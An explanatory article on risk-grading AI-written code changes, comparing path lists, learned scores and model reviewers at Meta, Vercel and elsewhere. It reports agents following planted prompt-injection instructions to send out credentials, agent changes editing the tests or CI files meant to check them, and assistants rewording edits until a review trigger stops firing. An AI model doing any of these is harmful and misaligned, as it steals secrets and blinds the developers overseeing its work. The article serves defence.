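A developer who wants to cause harm probably knows the codebase, and can read the list or infer it from earlier flags. The list mainly narrows that developer's choice of files. It also brings in a second person, though it doesn't distinguish a harmful edit from an honest one in the same folder. The second person must be independent, so a developer can't approve the work of an assistant she directed. Changes graded Low also need an ordinary review by somebody else. The random sample used to find misses helps too, because nobody can predict which changes it will include.

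An outsider may not need access to the code, because assistants read bug reports, documentation and web pages and may follow instructions hidden in them, which is called prompt injection. Companies increasingly run assistants inside their continuous integration services, where the assistants may have access to keys. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found coding agents, with differing safeguards, in the workflows of more than 6,000 of about 196,000 GitHub repositories (roughly 3%). That figure measures how many projects are exposed, not how often anyone attacks them.

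Dhuri's experiment gives a rough idea of how agents respond. One set of tasks included a planted instruction to send a credential to another address. With no gate, agents contacted the address in 3 of 15 runs and sent the credential in 2. Behind the gate, they tried in 3 of 30 runs. Agents pointed out the planted instruction in 27 of the 45 runs. Sometimes an agent called the instruction suspicious and followed it anyway, so a warning in the final message doesn't prove that the agent refused.

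If a misled assistant edits the refund calculation, the billing trigger fires as it would for any other change. The trigger doesn't help when the assistant does harm by running a command or editing an unlisted file. GitHub therefore recommends giving assistants in workflows read-only permissions by default, keeping their output from running as commands, and requiring human approval between analysis and any action that affects the live product.

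### Protecting the list and its check

A list is of little use if a change can rewrite it before being graded. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged changes by agents in popular public repositories. About 4.5% edited both the product's code and files that build, test or deploy it. Such a change can alter the tests meant to check it. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of these changes merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

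Most of those edits were presumably legitimate, since new code often needs a new build step. The data are from June and July 2025, and many maintainers of public projects work alone. But the figures show that people often don't look at this kind of change unless a rule requires it.

The web shop can deal with the known weaknesses as follows:

| Weakness | Defence |
|---|---|
| A file moves out of a listed folder | Match both the old and the new path |
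| The same text appears in a different form | Convert text to a standard form before matching it, and parse it where possible |
| New commits arrive after grading | Grade the whole change again after every push |
| One task produces several changes | Link them and show the reviewer their combined effect |
| A change edits the list or the grading script | Run both from the protected branch, and grade the edit at least High |
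| The check crashes or gets incomplete data | Block the merge until a person has reviewed the change |

Before matching, the script should convert the text to a standard form, with uniform letter case, spacing, line breaks and character encoding. The misses this prevents are mostly accidental, such as when an assistant spreads a SQL statement over three lines. The flag should still show the original text, so the reviewer sees what would enter the product.

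The grading job should load its script, list and workflow from the protected branch that the change would merge into, where nobody can merge without approval. It should read the proposed code only as text, because the code could interfere with its own grade or read the job's access keys if the job ran it.

The same protection should cover everything that can weaken the list: the code-owner file, the accepted secrets, the exceptions with expiry dates and the assistants' instructions. GitHub also recommends requiring human review for changes to two kinds of file that a team could easily forget: the settings file that connects an assistant to outside tools, often called `mcp.json`, and `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, which prepares the environment before Copilot's cloud agent starts work. It also recommends alerting security staff when an agent edits a workflow.

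An edit to the list is hard to judge from the diff, because a one-character change to a pattern can exclude a whole folder. The grading job could run the old and new lists on the past month's changes and show the reviewer every change whose risk level would drop. For example, if someone narrowed the billing pattern by mistake, the reviewer would see a refund fix from last week among those changes.

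**Failed checks.** A grading job can finish normally and still miss files. According to Soualhi and Suleiman, GitHub's programming interface doesn't always supply the full list of files for very large changes. In one of their datasets, 62 of 5,206 changes lacked a complete list. (In the other, nearly a fifth did, but almost all of those came from Claude Code, which suggests a fault in how that dataset was collected rather than a size limit alone.)

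They detected most of the incomplete lists in the smaller dataset by comparing the number of files received with the total that GitHub reported. The web shop's script can do the same, or get the list from Git directly. If the numbers differ, the change should go to a person.

If every grading failure goes to a person and the grading job crashes several times a day, developers will get used to asking for quick approval and reviewers to giving it. The team should log these failures separately and fix them as urgently as a broken build.

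### Whether to show the assistant the list

The results of Qu and colleagues are a good argument for telling the assistant where the boundaries are. If it knows that changes to refund code need the payments team's approval, it can avoid editing the billing folder unless the task requires it, and put any necessary edits there in a separate change, which is easier to review.

However, a list also shows where checking stops. One of Wynter's test changes broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs with the report, Haiku fixed the reported call and left the other three broken. Without the report, it repaired the fault every time. Haiku wasn't trying to evade anything, but it apparently treated the report as a complete description of the problem. An assistant could treat a list of risky folders the same way.

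The danger is greater if the assistant's task depends on getting a low grade, as when a developer tells it to "get this merged without a specialist review". The assistant may then rewrite the flagged part until the trigger stops firing, whether or not the change has become safer. Developers should ask only for the fix and let the grade be based on the resulting change.

The shop could also keep the highest grade that any version of a change has received until a person lowers it, so an assistant can't clear a High grade by rewording its edit. The drawback is that an accidental edit to the billing folder still needs a person's attention after the assistant has undone it, but a code owner can dismiss the flag in a minute.

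Keeping the list secret would be difficult, because it is usually in the repository that the assistant reads, and every flag gives a reason that reveals part of it. Secrecy would also make honest work harder, because developers couldn't tell why their changes were waiting or suggest a better pattern. It is still worth keeping private which unflagged changes somebody will sample and which past incidents the team uses to test the list, because this information loses its value once known.

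The web shop should therefore publish the list, tell the assistant that the list covers only known risks, and have it report anything else that looks dangerous. The assistant's summary of the list must be up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents follow an outdated description even when they recognise that the code contradicts it. If the refund code moves and the instruction file still names the old folder, the assistant may edit the code in its new folder without extra care. A script can prevent this by regenerating the summary from the list whenever the list changes.

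## Path and keyword lists compared with learned scores and language-model reviewers

The accidental misses in the previous section are a good reason to consider the two main alternatives to a list, learned risk scores and language-model reviewers. A learned risk score is a number that a statistical model calculates for each change, after training on past changes that did or didn't cause trouble. A language-model reviewer reads the change and gives a grade with reasons.

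### The case for a list and the case against it

A path or keyword list is predictable, easy to explain, and takes almost no computing to run. It works as soon as it is written because it doesn't need a history of faults to learn from. Text hidden in a change may mislead a language model, but it doesn't affect whether a path pattern matches a file.

Kawazoe adds an argument about trust. He keeps seeing teams let a language model block merges, find that it has called a harmless change risky, and quietly disable it within a month. His own service, in which the AI can only comment, stores the original events, the facts derived from them and the AI's suggestions in three separate tables, so a bad prompt can't corrupt the record of what happened. (He is building a product on this design.)

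Meta once used a path list and gave it up. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's code freezes, short periods such as Black Friday when it holds back changes to avoid outages. For a time, experts chose a set of paths and Meta froze only the changes that touched them. The list reflected the experts' beliefs about risk, had to be constantly updated by hand, and stopped harmless changes such as edits to comments.

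Adams and colleagues point out that static checks can't determine what a code change does. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* gives an example from Customer.io, which sells messaging software. A developer wrote a background job to find inactive users. The job needed an ID, an activity count and a date, so the developer passed an existing object with those three fields to an outside service, which stores everything it receives.

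The object also contained the complete user record, including names and email addresses. The type checker accepted the code and the tests passed. Customer.io's language-model reviewer followed the object's definition, found the personal data and sent the change to a person. A content trigger for "email" would have found no match in the new code. A trigger on calls to the outside service might have fired, but the match wouldn't have shown what the problem was. Companies pick their best examples for blog posts, and Bates doesn't say how many leaks the reviewer missed.

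### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta replaced its path list with the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The early version was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted facts about a change. It used around a dozen, such as the number of files modified and the author's experience with them. One was whether the code belonged to a critical service, so the model still relied partly on a classification made by people. The later version, according to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), is a language model further trained on Meta's own data, and it also highlights the risky lines.

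Adams and colleagues explain the score with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 changes, of which 10 cause incidents:

| | Causes an incident | Causes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 6 | 94 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 | 896 |

Picking 100 changes at random would catch one incident on average, so the score does six times better than chance. But 94 of the 100 changes it flags cause no incident, and it misses four incidents. Its 6% precision isn't comparable with the 26.9% for the web shop's shortened list, because far more changes need a specialist's review than cause an incident.

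The 60% is an illustration, and the published measurements are lower. When Abreu and colleagues flagged the riskiest 10% of changes, the regression caught 27.9% of incidents and the best language model caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. At 42%, the score in the example would catch four incidents instead of six. Meta may well have improved the score since 2024.

Training on past incidents mattered a great deal. When Abreu and colleagues skipped that training and only added a small standard classifier to the same language model to produce the score, the model caught fewer incidents than the regression.

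### A trained score against a prompted model

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap at Amazon's Prime Video in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*. They collected 149 commits that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't. They described each commit with 28 features, such as how deeply its code was nested, and trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the commits, giving it the diff, description, same 28 features, some business context and six labelled examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and recall.

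| Grader | Precision | Recall | Risky commits caught | Harmless commits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 93% | 79% | About 117 | About 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 78% | About 116 | About 620 |

Both caught nearly the same number of risky commits, but the prompted model flagged roughly 70 times as many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, though precision rose only from 14% with Sonnet 3.7 to 16% with Sonnet 4.5.

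The 93% is probably too optimistic. The test used past data, and the 149 risky commits apparently came from about 100 code reviews, so closely related commits may have been in both the training and test data. On a public collection of Apache projects, XGBoost's precision was 69%. Kurup and colleagues trained and tested the method within each dataset, so the results don't show that a model trained at one company works at another, although they present the method as suitable for new projects.

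The web shop couldn't train such a model. At one incident a month, collecting 149 would take more than twelve years. A model can also learn only from recorded harm. If the shop has never traced an overpaid refund to a code change, a model couldn't learn from the shop's history that the refund calculation is dangerous, but someone who knows the business can add it to a list in a minute.

### RADAR, stage by stage

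Meta's automatic approval system, RADAR, combines fixed lists, the Diff Risk Score and a language model. It first checks whether a person or a program submitted the change. For a program's change, the stages are as follows:

1. **The source.** Some programs rewrite code by fixed rules, with no language model involved. Once Meta has approved such a rewrite, its individual changes can merge without further review. Changes from Meta's AI maintenance agent come from stored prompts called runbooks. Each runbook needs a clean record over 60 days and has a daily limit. A denylist blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas, and a keyword rule excludes any with a word such as "test" in its name.
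2. **Fixed exclusions.** RADAR leaves out open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code that falls under SOX, a US law on financial reporting.
3. **The Diff Risk Score.** A change must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a strong record.
4. **The language-model reviewer.** It sorts every edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible way around a sign-in check. It approves only if all the edits are safe and it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
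5. **A delay.** The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Changes submitted by people go through similar stages with stricter limits. The path and phrase blocklists come after the first eligibility checks and before the language model. A change that touches a listed file or contains a listed phrase goes to an ordinary human review, whatever its score or the model's verdict would have been. By default, any other change must then score among the safest 5%. If it passes every check, its author can merge it at once, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A second, stricter set of checks can remove the need for that later review.

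The paper describes these path and phrase blocklists only for changes submitted by people. For AI agents, Meta relies mainly on each runbook's track record. That seems a poor fit for a team with few records, because an agent with a clean history can still edit a sensitive file for the first time. The web shop should apply its path list to changes from both people and AI agents.

The confidence score of 8 out of 10 may also be unreliable. The language model assigned it to its own answer, and the paper doesn't show how often answers with that score are right.

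### RADAR's results

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't measure how well it reviews code. The earlier results from Abreu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much selection alone could explain. Their best model placed about 89% of incidents in the riskier half of changes and 11% in the safer half, so the safer half would have about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate even without review. RADAR also applies stricter thresholds to many changes and favours formatting and dead code, so selection could plausibly account for most of the remaining gap.

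The rates are also per change reviewed, including about 204,000 changes that RADAR didn't merge. If most of those were never merged, they couldn't have caused an incident, and the rates among merged changes would be up to 1.6 times as high. That would still leave the incident rate at about one thirtieth.

A footnote in the paper is more informative than the ratios because it addresses what would have happened with a human review. Experts looked at every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though they worked at the company and made this judgement afterwards.

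Meta also loosened the score's threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports that safety was maintained. The paper gives an approval rate of 60.31% after the threshold was loosened but no earlier rate, and other parts of RADAR may have changed in the same period.

The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the cut about 77%. The median time spent in review fell by 35%.

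### Vercel's classifier and trial

Vercel, a web hosting company, published a smaller trial with more detail in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The repository holds the company's marketing site, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 changes a week. One of Google's Gemini models reads each change's diff, title and description and grades it HIGH or LOW. It must quote lines from the diff before giving a grade, and it answers LOW if it finds no evidence of risk.

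Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and any change to a path listed in the code-owner file needs human review.

The trial had three phases:

1. The model graded every change, but its grades had no effect. Vercel spent about three weeks revising the prompt.
2. The grade and its reasons appeared as a comment on each change, with a link for reporting mistakes.
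3. LOW changes merged without a human reviewer unless the author asked for one.

Vercel decided in advance to stop if the share of reverted changes rose above 5.1% (three times its usual level), rollbacks of released versions tripled, or the engineers turned against the system.

The model graded 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes. It graded about one security change in twelve LOW, and without the path rule those changes could have merged unread. Some of them were presumably harmless. The post doesn't explain who decided which changes counted as security changes.

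The model's default of LOW has the same weakness as a list of risky code that defaults to Low. In the Customer.io example, the personal data was in a definition outside the new code, so a model that reads only the diff would probably find no evidence of risk and answer LOW.

None of the 671 LOW changes that skipped review was reverted, and the post gives an upper bound of 0.6% for the true rate. Of the 513 LOW changes that a person reviewed, 2 (0.39%) were reverted. This suggests that skipping review does not greatly increase reverts, but the comparison is weak because there would be a 19% chance of both reverts falling in the reviewed group even if skipping review made no difference.

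Vercel didn't assign the changes at random either. The 513 LOW changes that were reviewed didn't require a review, and their authors may have asked for one when they were unsure. Seventy percent of those reviews contained no comments, so the trial mostly compared no review with very light review.

The classifier costs about five cents per assessment and $51 a week, which works out to more than 900 assessments a week. This suggests that Vercel grades most changes more than once.

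The author of a change can write text that the model reads, so Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, gives the model no tools, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. Vercel's post describes the worst result of a successful attack as one low-risk change merging without review, but an attacker would presumably want the model to rate a dangerous change LOW. The path rule protects better against this because instructions to the model can't disable it.

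### What reverts leave out

A revert usually happens after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing that change is the best fix. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead, and they make some reverts only as a precaution. A security hole may stay in the product for years without anyone reverting the change that caused it.

A trial of this size may also be too short to reveal some faults. At Vercel's current rate, 671 unreviewed changes would accumulate in about three weeks. If the web shop ran the same trial and merged a faulty refund calculation in the first week, the trial could end before the accounts were next due.

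Customer.io reports no production incidents after more than 500 changes approved by AI. By the 3/*n* rule, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Incident counts also have the same blind spots. A team could also count fixes to the same lines within two or three months. It could test the grader by adding known faults to copies of harmless changes and checking how it rates the altered copies.

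Reverts also don't show what the team loses when people stop reading each other's code. Vercel's engineers still voluntarily reviewed 43% of LOW changes, which suggests that some of them valued review for reasons other than preventing reverts.

### Extra reviewers for high-risk changes

One rollback in Vercel's trial followed an incident. The change had altered the rules that redirect visitors from one page to another. The model graded it HIGH, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. So a correct grade helps only if the review that follows finds the fault.

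Two randomised experiments at Meta tested what a team can do about this. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score. Half went through the usual process, and Meta assigned the other half an additional reviewer with relevant experience. Authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

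| Measure | Difference with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |

These differences are relative, so 13.09% more abandoned changes doesn't mean that authors abandoned 13% of all changes. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than the figures for RADAR or Vercel's trial. The delay was tiny, which should make the idea attractive to other companies.

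But the experiment didn't measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues caution that the lower final score is a model's output. Code authors may have reworked their changes just to lower the score, as an AI assistant might do to avoid a trigger.

The second experiment compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer on 5,372 changes. The new method favoured people who had recently worked with the author and the files. Reviewers it chose commented 9.94% more and approved 7.77% more changes, but the total number of comments and the final scores did not differ significantly. For the web shop, this probably means naming one suitable person when a trigger fires instead of notifying a whole team. The effect may differ in size because Meta tested a learned score, not a path list.

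### Which features predict vulnerable patches

A list also depends on whether the files it flags are the ones where faults occur. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) tested this for security faults in AI-written fixes. They had Llama 3.3, an open language model, write fixes for about 21,000 reported problems in public Python projects, and also examined fixes by a small GPT model and four agents. They ran three security scanners on each fix, kept the findings in files that at least two scanners flagged, and checked those by hand. Llama's fixes contained 135 confirmed new vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' fixes for the same problems.

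The number of files changed was the most consistent predictor of a vulnerable fix. Llama's vulnerable fixes touched 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its fixes, and the other systems differed in the same direction. The effect was small for Llama, and the method may exaggerate it, because a fix with more edited code gives the scanners more chances to agree. The number of lines was not a useful predictor, as Llama's vulnerable fixes contained fewer lines than its average fix.

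Editing sensitive file types, such as `.conf`, `.yml` and `.json`, generally didn't predict vulnerabilities. The exception, the agent OpenHands, rests on a single case. One of its 11 vulnerable fixes (9%) touched such a file, compared with about 1% of all its fixes.

This isn't much of an argument against path lists. Only 0.7% of all Llama's fixes touched a sensitive file type, so we would expect about one such case among its 131 vulnerable fixes even if file type had no connection to vulnerability. Sajadi and colleagues also tested file types, not folders chosen for what their code does, so their results don't show whether `/billing/` is as poor a trigger as a pattern for all `.json` files.

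Kurup and colleagues found that measures of a change's size, including the number of files, added nothing useful once their model had features of the code itself. They were predicting outages rather than vulnerabilities, which may explain the difference. Either way, the number of files is a weak signal that belongs in a score, except for a generous upper limit like Vercel's.

### Dividing the work

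The web shop can use both methods if it decides in advance which triggers a model may override. A model should always be able to raise a level, because a wrong increase leads only to an unnecessary review. For example, it might detect that the shared account function now returns an empty result instead of stopping with an error, a change that no trigger on the list would catch.

Letting a model lower a level is riskier. In the example week, the shorter list flagged 26 changes, of which 7 needed the extra review. Vercel's model graded 8% of security changes LOW. Suppose a model wrongly cleared the same share of the changes that needed review, and correctly cleared 80% of the 19 false positives. The code owners would save about seven and a half hours a week but miss a change that needed their review roughly every two weeks. That would be reasonable for code where a fault would do little harm,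 but not for refunds.

| Trigger | May a model lower the level? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed secret | No | The key works whatever the surrounding code does |
| The list, the grading script, workflows and assistants' instructions | No | The edit could weaken the model's own checks |
| Refund calculation and tenant boundary | No | Faults are costly and may go unnoticed for weeks |
| SQL that deletes data | No | The loss may be permanent |
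| 100 or more changed files | No | A model could overlook one bad edit among hundreds |
| Words such as "token" outside the listed folders | Yes | The word has several harmless meanings, and the context usually makes clear which one applies |
| Unlisted folder at the default of Medium | Yes | Most such changes are probably harmless |

The standard complaint about path lists is that they flag corrected comments in the authentication folder as high-risk. A parser can identify these changes without a language model by removing the comments from the old and new code and comparing what remains. If the two versions are identical, the team can safely lower the change's risk level, provided that none of its tools treat comments as instructions.

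The combining rule is then a small extension of the maximum:

risk level = max(highest fixed minimum, adjusted level)

The triggers marked "No" set the fixed minimums. The adjusted level starts as the highest level from the remaining triggers and the default, and the model can then raise or lower it. The refund fix stays Critical however the model rates its three lines. Unlike GitLab's formula, this one lets a model relax some of the triggers.

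If the model fails or gives an invalid answer, the triggers' level should stand. Vercel does something similar by sending the change to an ordinary human review. The shop should log the triggers' level, the model's level and the final level separately, and its weekly sample of unflagged changes should include some whose level the model lowered. When the provider replaces the model, the shop should first run the new version in silent mode, since it may grade the same changes differently.
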